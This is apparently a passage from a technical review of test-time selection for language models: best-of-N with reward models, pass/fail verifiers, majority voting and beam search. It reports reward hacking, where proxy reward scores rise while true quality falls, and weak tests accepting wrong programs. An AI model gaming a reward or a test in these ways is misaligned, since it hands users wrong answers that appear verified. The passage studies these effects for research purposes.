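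With equal spreads the exponent is zero, and the error shrinks more slowly than any power of N. The earlier example of a normal-score verifier with a pass@1 of 10% has equal spreads. Nearly every pool contains a correct answer by N = 100, yet even with 1,000 responses the verifier chooses a wrong one 29% of the time. A curve that appears to flatten at large N may therefore still be rising towards 100%, but too slowly for the experiment to detect.

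### A similar formula for beam search

In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) derived a formula that closely resembles n* but uses a different assumption. They study beam search, which builds an answer one reasoning step at a time. At each step, the system generates k continuations of each of the k partial answers it has kept, scores all k² continuations, and keeps the k highest-scoring ones.

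Their argument concerns *overestimation bias*. If each score is the true quality plus random noise, the highest of many scores probably belongs to a candidate whose noise was unusually favourable, so it overstates that candidate's quality. Dalal and colleagues consider one correct candidate among n − 1 wrong ones, all with normal noise of the same standard deviation σ. The correct candidate's true quality is higher by Δ. The best wrong candidate gains about σ√(2 log(n − 1)) from being the highest of many, and the correct candidate, being alone, gains nothing. The gain exceeds Δ once the pool is larger than

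$$\hat{n} = 1 + \exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Dalal and colleagues call this the maximum useful pool. It depends on both assumptions. With equal noise, n* would be infinite, because neither group's maximum grows faster. The decline comes entirely from holding the number of correct candidates at one, as in the fixed pool discussed earlier. If Δ = σ, the formula gives a maximum useful pool of two, but the normal-score verifier in the earlier example had this separation and its accuracy was still rising in sampled pools of 1,000. Even in a fixed pool larger than n̂, where a wrong candidate will probably win, choosing the top score still beats choosing at random. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that additional correct candidates would make search more favourable, and present n̂ as a conservative bound.

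In the experiments, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 5,975 questions in ten subjects, using beam widths from 1 to 4. One scorer used perplexity to measure the model's confidence in its text. The other was a *process reward model*, which a separate team had trained to judge individual reasoning steps.

| Model | Perplexity, width 1 → 4 | Process reward model, width 1 → 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
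| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% → 71.4% | 71.7% → 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% → 54.3% | 59.2% → 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% → 38.5% | 42.3% → 51.2% |

The scorer clearly made a difference. The two declines are less certain, because the standard errors at width 4 were 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral. The results also don't test the formula, because Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ, and inferred the maximum useful width for each scorer from the same accuracies that it was supposed to predict. With the process reward model, accuracy was highest at width 4 for all three models, so the experiment did not reach a point where widening the beam further lowered accuracy. Wider beams would have taken too long to run, since one run on one subject at width 4 already took about a week on a single GPU.

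### Stopping before the turnover

Yano and colleagues used n* to create an early-stopping rule that needs no correctness labels. Once a pool contains at least 32 responses, the method fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores. It treats the distribution with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers and the other as the scores of wrong ones. If the lower distribution has the larger spread, the method computes n* and stops sampling as soon as the pool has reached that size. It then returns the highest-scoring response.

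They tested the rule on 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, mostly in mathematics, with 10,000 stored responses per pair. The table gives results for four reward models and a planned pool of 8,192 responses. The "falling problems" are those on which Yano and colleagues observed reward hacking.

| Reward model | All problems: full pool → early stop | Falling problems: full pool → early stop | Computation saved |
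| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3% → 37.3% | 3.7% → 7.9% | 28% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3-4B | 37.5% → 37.6% | 17.9% → 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3-8B | 39.5% → 39.4% | 4.9% → 8.6% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B RM-RB2 | 34.3% → 35.0% | 5.7% → 11.6% | 32% |

The rule saves a fifth to a third of the computation with almost no loss of accuracy, but it is a weak remedy for the decline. On the problems where accuracy fell as the pool grew, accuracy with 32 responses was between 16% and 25%, and the rule recovered less than half of the accuracy lost with larger pools. With a planned pool of 256, it lowered overall accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points for all four reward models.

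The figures for the falling problems may also exaggerate the decline. A random sample of 8,192 from the 10,000 stored responses includes the top-scored one 82% of the time, so accuracy on each problem at that sample size depends largely on whether that response is correct. If Yano and colleagues chose the falling problems by how their curves ended, as the very low accuracies suggest, some were included because one response happened to be wrong.

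The rule also depends on the higher-scoring cluster being the correct one. On 11% of problem instances, wrong answers had the higher average score. If correct answers also have the larger spread, which was true of 1.4% of instances, the rule can stop sampling just before a delayed gain. If wrong answers have both the higher mean and the larger spread, accuracy falls steadily and the rule never takes effect. Where accuracy rises steadily, stopping can save computation but cannot improve the answers. The two clusters also need not correspond to correctness at all, and might instead separate long answers from short ones.

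A more basic difficulty is that the assumption of normal scores seems to predict too much decline. On 71% of instances, correct answers had the higher mean score and wrong answers had the larger spread. If all of those scores were normal, accuracy would eventually fall to zero on every one of those instances. Yet average accuracy over all problems was still rising slightly between 4,096 and 8,192 responses with all four reward models. On some problems, n* may be above 8,192. But standard deviation also measures both tails, so wrong answers can have a large one because some of them score very low, and those answers are never selected. Many of the score distributions that Yano and colleagues measured have their longer tail on the low side, so comparing standard deviations probably overstates the danger.

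### Bounded scores and other tails

Many reward models give scores with a fixed maximum, such as probabilities, but this need not change which answer is selected. Squeezing normal scores into the range from 0 to 1 preserves their order, so the choices stay the same unless rounding creates ties. If correct and wrong answers have different maximum scores, the chance of selecting from the group with the higher maximum approaches 1 as more responses are sampled. If they share a maximum, the same is true of the group whose scores are more densely concentrated just below it. If both groups are concentrated there at the same rate, the chance of selecting a correct answer approaches a value between 0 and 1.

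Gui and colleagues examine how the shape of the error distribution's tail matters when a score is the true quality plus an error. They assume that quality has an upper and a lower limit and that the error is independent of it. A very high score then requires a large error, even for the best response. To reach the same score, a bad response needs an error that is larger by the difference in quality, and the shape of the tail determines how much less likely that larger error is.

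Take the simplest case, in which a correct answer has quality 1, a wrong one has quality 0, and pass@1 is 30%:

- With normal errors, the extra error becomes ever less likely relative to the smaller one as the score rises. The highest scores belong almost entirely to correct answers, and accuracy rises to 100%.
- With Laplace errors, whose tails shrink exponentially, the extra error is always less likely by the same factor. If the scale of the errors is 1, that factor is e, and accuracy levels off at 54%.
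- With power-law errors, such as those of Student's t-distribution, the extra error eventually makes almost no difference. An extreme score then contains no information about correctness, and accuracy returns to 30%.

Accuracy rises and then falls only with the power-law errors, and even then it falls toward pass@1, not toward zero as in the theory of Yano and colleagues. The limits differ because Gui and colleagues here give good and bad responses the same error distribution. When they let the spread of normal errors vary with quality, accuracy in very large pools approached the quality level with the largest errors. If that level is below average, selecting from a large pool is worse than choosing at random. This extends the result about unequal spreads from two groups to a continuous range of quality.

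Gui and colleagues checked these predictions in simulations with pools of up to 512 responses, whose quality was spread evenly over a fixed range. Neither normal nor Laplace errors ever caused the quality of the selected response to decline. Student's t errors with between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom, which have very heavy tails, always did. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at 512 responses, although in theory it must eventually fall. In one simulation where worse responses had larger errors, quality fell even though the score ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

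### Adjusting selection to the tail

If heavy tails make the highest scores unreliable, a system could measure the tail for each prompt and choose more cautiously when it is heavy. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, propose a method of this kind. Instead of always returning the top response, it picks one at random, giving higher-scoring responses more weight. For a response with score r between 0 and 1, the weight is

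$$w = \left[1 + (\alpha-1)\frac{r}{\lambda}\right]^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

Here λ controls how strongly scores count, and α lies between 1 and 2. As α approaches 1, the weight becomes exponential in the score, and at α = 2 it is linear. With λ = 0.1, a response that scores 1.0 gets about 148 times the weight of one that scores 0.5 under the exponential rule, but only 1.8 times under the linear rule.

The method sets α from an estimate of κ, which describes how closely the scores cluster near the maximum. The fraction of responses within a distance u of the maximum is roughly u<sup>1/κ</sup>. With κ = 2, one response in ten lies within 0.01 of the maximum, and with κ = 0.5, one in 10,000 does. Hsu and colleagues call the first tail heavy and the second light, although a heavy tail usually means one that contains rare values far above the rest. They estimate κ from the top few scores with the Hill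 estimator, a standard tool of extreme value theory, and move α towards 2 as κ grows. They argue that aggressive selection gains little and risks a lot when high scores are plentiful, but is needed to find high scores when they are rare.

Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with three language models, four reward models and up to 1,024 responses. In their plots, accuracy under ordinary best-of-N typically rose and then fell. With a fixed linear weighting, accuracy did not fall but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than the linear weighting and also avoided the decline. The researchers note that the estimate of κ can be noisy with fewer than 50 responses and inaccurate when the scores form several clusters.

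A deeper limitation of the method is that κ measures how densely all the scores crowd towards the maximum, whether or not the responses there are correct. When κ is large, the method becomes cautious even if nearly all of the top responses are correct and choosing the highest-scoring one would be safe. Yano and colleagues likewise note that best-of-N can keep improving under a heavy overall tail, provided that correct answers dominate the tail.

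Evidence from real reward models also suggests that scores alone are little help in predicting a decline. Gui and colleagues took 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, with 32 responses per prompt, and tried to predict where a smaller pool would give better results on held-out prompts. Two of their predictors require correctness labels. The first, how far accuracy among the top eighth of scores fell below overall accuracy, ranked a case that benefited from a smaller pool above one that did not 98% of the time. The second, ordinary pairwise ranking accuracy, did so 97% of the time. The spread of the top scores, which needs no labels, did so only 36% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This spread is not the Hill estimator, and only 9 of the 130 test cases benefited, so the result does not settle whether Best-of-Tails works. It is consistent with the theory, in which a decline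 depends on how correct and wrong answers compare at the highest scores, and the overall distribution of scores does not determine that.

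## Pass/fail checks and majority votes: why accuracy levels off

Many systems choose from a pool without ranking the responses by score. Some run a pass/fail check on each response and submit one that passes. Others take a vote and submit the most common answer. In both cases, accuracy usually rises with the size of the pool and then levels off, often far below coverage.

### The pass/fail formula

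Suppose a verifier accepts or rejects each of N responses to one problem. The system submits a random accepted response. If the verifier rejects them all, the system submits nothing, which counts as a failure. As before, p is pass@1, T is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts, and F is its false positive rate. A response is correct and accepted with probability a = pT, and it is accepted, whether correct or not, with probability s = pT + (1 − p)F.

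The verifier rejects all N responses with probability (1 − s)<sup>N</sup>, and otherwise the system submits something. Whatever it submits is correct with probability a/s, the share of accepted responses that are correct. End-to-end accuracy is the product:

$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

Iyengar proves this formula and extends it to pools drawn from several language models. A larger pool changes only the second factor, which can only grow, so accuracy on a fixed problem never falls as N increases, but levels off at a/s.

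If a problem has a pass@1 of 10% and the verifier accepts 90% of correct responses and 5% of wrong ones, then a = 0.09, s = 0.135, and the ceiling is 67%.

| N | Coverage | Chance of submitting anything | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 14% | 9% |
| 3 | 27% | 35% | 24% |
| 10 | 65% | 77% | 51% |
| 30 | 96% | 99% | 66% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 67% |

False positives reduce accuracy only slightly in small pools. A verifier that never accepted a wrong response would raise accuracy by about one percentage point at N = 3, but by 33 points at N = 100.

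With a single response, the verifier lowers accuracy slightly below pass@1, because it rejects some correct responses and the system has nothing else to submit. Iyengar found a larger loss on SWE-Bench Verified, where submitting only fixes with a verifier score above 0.5 lowered the one-attempt success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. A strict threshold lowers a but usually raises a/s, so it becomes more useful as the pool grows. With thresholds set from a small labelled sample, Iyengar's planning method used no filter for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more.

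The formula also implies that the system can stop at the first accepted response without losing accuracy, because further sampling does not make an accepted response more likely to be correct. In Iyengar's simulations on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, stopping there gave about the same success rate and used 5% to 25% less of the budget.

The ceiling depends heavily on the problem. With the same verifier, it is 95% when pass@1 is 50%, and 15% when pass@1 is 1%. On hard problems, wrong responses outnumber correct ones by so much that most of the responses that pass are wrong, even when the false positive rate is low.

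### False positives on HumanEval and MBPP

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested whether a cheap model could match an expensive one by trying repeatedly until its answer passed a check. It used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks. Each task comes with a few tests, which served as the verifier. Extended versions of the benchmarks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, add many more tests, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all. A false positive was a program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones.

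One HumanEval task, for example, asks for the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote a program that picked out the positive numbers but also converted each one to an integer, so 2.5 became 2. The program passed because the original tests contained only integers.

Stroebl and colleagues collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. They estimated each model's ceiling as the share of its accepted programs that were correct. The ceiling rose almost linearly with the model's pass@1. For many of the weaker models, it was below the pass@1 of GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, so even unlimited sampling could not make them as accurate as a single GPT-4o attempt.

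Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks in the analysis, fewer than 90% of accepted programs were correct. The ceilings for the weakest models are less certain because they exclude tasks on which a model never passed the original tests. One model, Command Light, failed all 1,000 attempts on many tasks. Some of the false positives are debatable, because a task description may not specify what a program should do with unusual input such as an empty list.

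Two years later, Iyengar reanalysed the programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released. Iyengar presents this as a replication, but the two papers use "false positive rate" for different quantities. Stroebl and colleagues mostly measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. Iyengar's rate rose with the model's strength, which looks like the opposite of the earlier pattern. On the original HumanEval tests, it rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and its rank correlation with pass@1 was 0.97 across 17 models. On MBPP, the correlation was 0.95 across ten models.

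Both patterns can hold at once. Suppose a weak model has a pass@1 of 10% and the tests accept 2% of its wrong programs, while a strong model has a pass@1 of 90% and the tests accept 30% of its wrong programs. If every correct program passes, 15% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with only 3% of the strong model's, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs, even though each one is more likely to pass.

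Iyengar also extended the analysis to new data, running 80,403 CodeContests programs, and found the same ordering among three models. For reward models, the pattern depended on how the threshold was set. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each language model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted more wrong answers from the larger model. The stronger model's answers, both right and wrong, had scored higher overall, so a threshold tuned on one language model may be too lenient for a stronger one.

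### When wrong answers carry a penalty

So far, a wrong answer has counted as no worse than no answer. In practice, a subtle bug may do more harm than a missing program, so Stroebl and colleagues also measured net value. A correct program earned 1 point, a false positive lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, and submitting nothing earned 0. For each model, they took 200 programs per HumanEval task, shuffled them 1,000 times and recorded the average value for a system that gave up after K attempts.

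More attempts never reduced the value when there was no penalty, but with a penalty the best number of attempts was often below 10. At a penalty of 4, it was at most 5 for all four models in the main comparison, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero. For the Code Llama and Command models, however, false positives accumulated more slowly, and the best number was much higher when the penalty was small. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

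The formula shows that a best number of attempts greater than zero but finite cannot come from a single task. With a penalty c for each false positive, the expected value of N attempts is

$$V_N = \left(1-(1-s)^N\right)\left[\frac{a}{s} - c\left(1-\frac{a}{s}\right)\right]$$

The quantity in square brackets is the average value of a submitted answer. It does not depend on N, so every extra attempt helps if it is positive and hurts if it is negative. With a penalty of 4, for example, sampling is worthwhile only if more than 80% of accepted answers are correct.

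The best number of attempts can be in between only when the system uses the same limit for easy and hard tasks. Stroebl and colleagues give a simple model of this, with values taken from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total and have a pass@1 of 87%, and hard tasks have a pass@1 of 13%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. With a penalty of 1, the formula gives these results:

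| N | Value on an easy task | Value on a hard task | Average value | Accuracy | Share of submitted answers that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.84 | −0.09 | 0.449 | 56% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.92 | −0.14 | 0.472 | 64% | 21% |
| 3 | 0.93 | −0.18 | 0.461 | 67% | 24% |
| 5 | 0.93 | −0.22 | 0.445 | 70% | 27% |
| 10 | 0.93 | −0.25 | 0.434 | 71% | 28% |

The second attempt adds more value on the easy tasks than it loses on the hard ones. After that, nearly all the easy tasks have an accepted program, and further attempts mostly add false positives on hard tasks. The average value therefore peaks at N = 2, even though accuracy is still rising at N = 10. Stroebl and colleagues found this kind of decline, which results from the penalty for wrong answers and the mix of tasks, not from a tendency of larger pools to replace correct answers with wrong ones.

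### Why late acceptances are less reliable

On a single task, an answer accepted on the tenth attempt is as likely to be correct as one accepted on the first. But a task's difficulty is usually unknown, and each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard. In the example above, 42% of all tasks are hard, compared with 83% of tasks whose first program fails the tests. An answer accepted on the first attempt is wrong 16% of the time, one accepted on the second attempt 42% of the time, and one accepted on the third 58%. With further attempts, the error rate approaches 63%, the share of accepted answers to hard tasks that are wrong.

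Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, make this argument about training data. Some training methods sample many solutions to each mathematics problem and teach the model to prefer those that a verifier accepts. Sampling more solutions brings in problems the model rarely solves. They proved that if the verifier has the same false positive rate on every problem, and every level of ability is equally likely beforehand, then the more attempts it takes to get a passing solution, the more likely that solution is to be false.

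To check this, they generated up to eight solutions per problem with the model Qwen3-8B and compared the final answers with reference answers. They sorted the problems by how many attempts it took to get both a solution that passed and one that failed. Three mathematicians with PhDs then examined 100 passing solutions from each group without knowing which group each came from. Two language models judged samples of 1,000 per group.

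| Judge | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematicians | 28% false | 35% false | 49% false |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

The rise from 28% to 49% is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The rise from 28% to 35% is only about one standard error. The percentages rise in all three rows, but the language models found at most about half as many false positives as the mathematicians did.

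Since these solutions had already matched the reference answer, most of the false positives were probably correct answers with faulty reasoning. A model trained on them may learn the faulty reasoning, but they would not lower accuracy on a benchmark that grades only final answers. The groups contain different problems, so the results do not show that further sampling on a given problem makes its accepted solutions worse. The results are consistent with the formula, in which the extra false positives come from harder problems.

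Late acceptances do not reduce end-to-end accuracy either. Without them the system would have submitted nothing on those problems, so even an answer with a 40% chance of being right is a gain. They do lower the share of submitted answers that are correct, which matters if someone uses those answers without checking them.

### Asking more judges

Calling a verifier several times and taking the majority verdict reduces errors that vary randomly from call to call. But when most calls make the same error, the vote can make that error more likely.

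Iyengar describes each response by the probability that a single judge call accepts it. Suppose this probability is 75% for 60% of wrong responses and 5% for the other 40%. One call then accepts 47% of wrong responses. A majority of many calls accepts nearly all of the first group and almost none of the second, or about 60% of wrong responses overall. If every call accepts the same 90% of correct responses, the majority also accepts 90% of them. With a pass@1 of 40%, majority voting therefore lowers the accuracy ceiling from 56% to 50%.

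Write T<sub>k</sub> and F<sub>k</sub> for the shares of correct and wrong responses that a majority of k calls accepts. The ceiling with k calls is lower than with one call exactly when

$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1}$$

A rise in false positives therefore doesn't necessarily lower the ceiling, because acceptance of correct responses may rise even more. If each call in the same example had a 60% chance of accepting each correct response, a majority vote over many calls would accept nearly all of them, and the ceiling would rise from 46% to 53%.

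Iyengar's comparison of nine judge calls with one, mentioned earlier, used answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and sent each call to one of eight judges at random. On MATH-500, the extra calls raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.05, and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.03. The judges shared many errors, and a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. End-to-end accuracy changed by only −0.3 to +0.1 points, depending on pool size.

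On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the extra calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct ones by 7%. The ceiling rose on 86% of questions, and accuracy improved by 1.2 points with 4 answers per question and by 4.8 points with 64. Whether more judging is worthwhile therefore depends on how many errors the judges share, which one can measure on a small labelled sample.

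A standard formula from survey statistics expresses how much shared errors reduce the value of a panel. If the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, then n judges are worth about as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, cite a study by Kohli in which nine different judge models had an average error correlation of 0.39. By this formula the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. However many judges one added with the same correlation, the panel would never be worth more than 2.6.

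### The ceiling on majority voting

A system can also choose an answer by majority vote, without a verifier. It samples N responses and submits the most common final answer. This works for problems with short answers, such as a number, but not directly for programs or essays, because two of them are rarely identical.

As N grows, the share of responses that give each answer approaches the model's probability of producing it, so the majority vote settles on the model's most probable answer. Accuracy on the problem then approaches 100% if that answer is correct and zero if it is wrong. Bay and Yearick conclude that average accuracy on a benchmark levels off at the share of problems on which the most probable answer is correct.

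The correct answer can win a majority vote without appearing in most responses, because the vote goes to the most common answer. If a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and spreads the rest over many different wrong answers, the correct answer wins when enough responses are sampled. But if 40% of responses instead agree on one wrong answer, that answer wins, and sampling more responses makes this more certain. On such a problem, coverage (the chance that at least one response is correct) approaches 100% as the sample grows, while the accuracy of the vote approaches zero.

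A vote can therefore become less accurate as the pool grows, which a pass/fail check cannot do on a fixed problem. The average over a benchmark can also rise and then fall. Suppose a model answers half the problems correctly 80% of the time and the other half 45% of the time, and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise:

| N | Problems answered correctly 80% of the time | Problems answered correctly 45% of the time | Average |
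| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 45% | 63% |
| 3 | 90% | 43% | 66% |
| 11 | 99% | 37% | 68% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 16% | 58% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Majority voting quickly reaches nearly 100% accuracy on the first kind of problem as more responses are sampled. On the second kind, the wrong answer is only slightly more common than the correct one, so accuracy falls slowly, and most of the decline comes after accuracy on the first kind has stopped improving.

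Accuracy mostly levelled off in the data that Bay and Yearick analysed, a public release of answers to MATH-500 from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with 256 responses per problem. A single response was right about 27% of the time. Voting raised accuracy to 45% by about 64 responses, and further responses changed it little. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct response, reached 88%, so the correct answer was in the pool but lost the vote on 43% of problems. Scattered errors helped the vote a good deal, because the correct answer could win with less than half the votes. The model gave the correct answer more than half the time on only 20% of problems, so most of the problems that voting got right were ones the model usually got wrong.

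Results from larger models are similar. With 10,000 responses per problem on GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached about 100% coverage, but voting accuracy levelled off at 87%, up from 77% for a single response. Iyengar reports that on the harder MATH benchmark, the same model's voting accuracy stayed near 43% while coverage reached 98%. The title of Bay and Yearick's paper is therefore stronger than its measurements support. They prove that voting gets worse on problems where the most probable answer is wrong, but their benchmark curves show a plateau.

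Bay and Yearick also checked whether the plateau arises because repeated responses from one model are correlated. They had the 256 responses from five separate sessions, so they could test whether a problem's success rate varied between sessions by more than chance. It barely did, with an estimated correlation of 0.0007, so the responses behaved like independent draws. Voting stopped improving because the most probable answer was wrong on many problems, which more draws of the same kind cannot change.

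### Stalling and falling

The effects of a larger pool on two selection rules are easiest to compare when both rules use the same scores. The three-bin verifier from the earlier example put 35% of responses in the middle bin, where about two thirds were correct, and 10% in the top bin, where only a fifth were. Suppose a system treats both bins as a pass and submits a passing response at random. Then a = 0.25 and s = 0.45.

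| N | Random accepted response | Top-scored response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% | 30% |
| 2 | 39% | 40% |
| 4 | 50% | 45% |
| 8 | 55% | 39% |
| 16 | 56% | 28% |
| 64 | 56% | 20% |

Accuracy under the pass/fail rule levels off because the proportion of correct responses among those it accepts stays the same for any pool size. Top-score selection picks from the top bin more often as the pool grows, so its accuracy declines even with no penalty for wrong answers and no change in the mix of problems. The same decline can occur when a system filters responses with tests and then ranks those that pass by score.

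A selection rule whose accuracy cannot decline as more responses are sampled can still be less accurate than choosing the top-scoring response. On SWE-Bench Verified, Iyengar compared top-score selection with accepting fixes above a threshold of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. With 16 attempts, choosing the top score beat the best threshold by 4.4 points. On MATH-500, choosing the answer with the highest combined score from a set of weak verifiers gave an accuracy of 86% to 93% with 4 to 64 answers, compared with about 81% for accepting answers by judge. On GPQA, the combined score reached only about 43%, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge call per answer. Discarding the ranking protects a system from misleading top scores, but it also discards the accurate information in those scores.

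## Measured accuracy curves in mathematics, preference tasks and document search

In theory, the accuracy of top-score selection can rise, level off or fall as the pool of responses grows. Experiments with real scorers have produced all three results, sometimes from the same pool.

### A fitted curve for preference tasks

In preference tasks, such as answering a user's open-ended request, no response is simply right or wrong, so researchers measure the average quality of the selected response instead of its accuracy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed a very large number of ratings, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They labelled pairs of responses with the gold model and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then selected responses with a proxy and scored the winners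 with the gold model. As they sampled more responses, the winners' proxy score kept rising, while their gold score rose and then fell.

Gao and colleagues described the gain in gold score over a single response with a simple curve:

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here n is the pool size. The quantity under the square root is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much the selected responses differ from the model's usual ones. The coefficient α sets the initial gain, and β sets how strongly the gain reverses. The researchers proposed the curve after seeing results for pools of up to 1,000 responses and found that it still fitted at 60,000. Both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy.

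The gain is largest at d = α/2β and has vanished at twice that distance. Because d grows so slowly with n, the fall is very gradual. If the peak is at 100 responses, for example, the gain only returns to zero at about five million:

| Pool size | Share of the maximum gain |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 41% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 100 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 74% |

An experiment that stopped at 1,000 responses would find only a small loss, which is easy to mistake for a plateau.

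The formula describes the range of n that the researchers measured, but it cannot hold for every n, because with any positive β it predicts that quality eventually falls without limit, and a selected response cannot be worse than the worst one. Gui and colleagues, by contrast, proved that some kinds of scoring error never cause a fall in quality. The gold model also makes errors, so a lower gold score does not necessarily mean that people would like the response less.

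### A long plateau in mathematics

Accuracy on mathematics problems with known answers can be measured without a gold model. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to generate 10,000 responses to each of 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from the harder MATH benchmark. They selected answers by majority vote, by the highest score from the reward model ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, and by a vote weighted by that score. Under all three rules, accuracy rose at first and levelled off at around 100 responses, while coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct response, kept rising.

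On MATH, the 8-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 responses to 98.4% with 10,000. The selection rule that gained most over this range raised the share of problems solved from 40.5% to 41.4%, or about one problem out of 128. Its selection accuracy therefore fell from 49% to 42%, almost cancelling the growth in coverage. The end of the curve is the least certain part because Brown and colleagues had only one pool of 10,000 responses per problem.

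ArmoRM had scored highly for reasoning on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. This test roughly measures the AUC, which determines the first step of an accuracy curve but not where it levels off.

A better verifier could have found at least some of the rare correct responses that ArmoRM missed. No verifier could have recognised them if they were lucky guesses with nonsensical reasoning, so Brown and colleagues read 105 correct GSM8K responses from the smaller model and found valid reasoning in 96. On problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 of the 15 responses they read had valid reasoning, and three of the other four belonged to a problem with a wrong reference answer. They did not check responses to MATH, where better selection could have raised accuracy far more.

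### Six newer reward models

Yano and colleagues tested their stopping rule on the public release of these responses, which covers more language models and benchmarks. They scored it with six newer reward models, all of them highly ranked on RewardBench 2, and published average accuracies for four:

| Reward model | N = 32 | N = 256 | N = 1,024 | N = 8,192 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6% | 35.1% | 36.1% | 37.3% |
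| Skywork-V2 Qwen3-4B | 33.1% | 35.4% | 36.5% | 37.5% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 36.4% | 37.9% | 39.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B RM-RB2 | 31.5% | 33.0% | 33.7% | 34.3% |

Average accuracy rose with every doubling of the pool for all four reward models. It rose by 1.8 to 4.1 points between 128 and 8,192 responses, so the plateau at 100 responses is not a general limit on reward models. These gains are small for a pool 64 times larger, and the two experiments used different sets of problems.

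Some of the curves for individual benchmarks and language models rose and then fell. Yano and colleagues found that accuracy fell particularly often with a fifth reward model, RAMO-Llama3.1-8B. On the problems in their early-stopping test where accuracy fell, the smallest Skywork model's accuracy stayed near 16% up to 512 responses before it dropped.

A single wrong response per problem could produce almost the same curve, which is the weakness already noted in these figures. Suppose each problem has 10,000 responses and one wrong response scores higher than all the others. A random sample of n responses includes it with probability n/10,000, and the selected answer is then wrong. Suppose also that in samples without it, the selected answer is correct 16.7% of the time for any n.

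| N | Measured accuracy | Accuracy with one dominant wrong response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| 512 | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| 1,024 | 15.1% | 15.0% |
| 2,048 | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| 4,096 | 10.3% | 9.9% |
| 8,192 | 3.7% | 3.0% |

The same calculation roughly fits Skywork-V2 Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B RM-RB2, with slightly different starting accuracies. It fails for Skywork-V2 Qwen3-4B, whose accuracy on the falling problems was still 17.9% at 8,192 responses.

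The good fit may occur because these problems really do have very rare wrong answers with extreme scores, as the distractor account predicts, or it may only reflect how the researchers chose the problems. Sampling 10,000 new responses to each problem would distinguish these explanations.

### Do wrong answers vary more?

The theory for normally distributed scores predicts that accuracy rises and then falls as more responses are sampled when correct answers have the higher average score but wrong answers have the larger variance. Yano and colleagues published score statistics for six reward models on three sources of responses. Correct answers had the higher average in all 18 combinations, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. The two exceptions came from Skywork-V2 Qwen3-4B.

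These statistics could be misleading if they pool scores from many problems, because pooled variance includes differences between problems as well as differences between responses to the same problem. Wrong answers come disproportionately from hard problems. If average scores differ more among hard problems than among easy ones, the pooled wrong answers will have the larger variance, even if the scores of wrong and correct answers vary equally within each problem.

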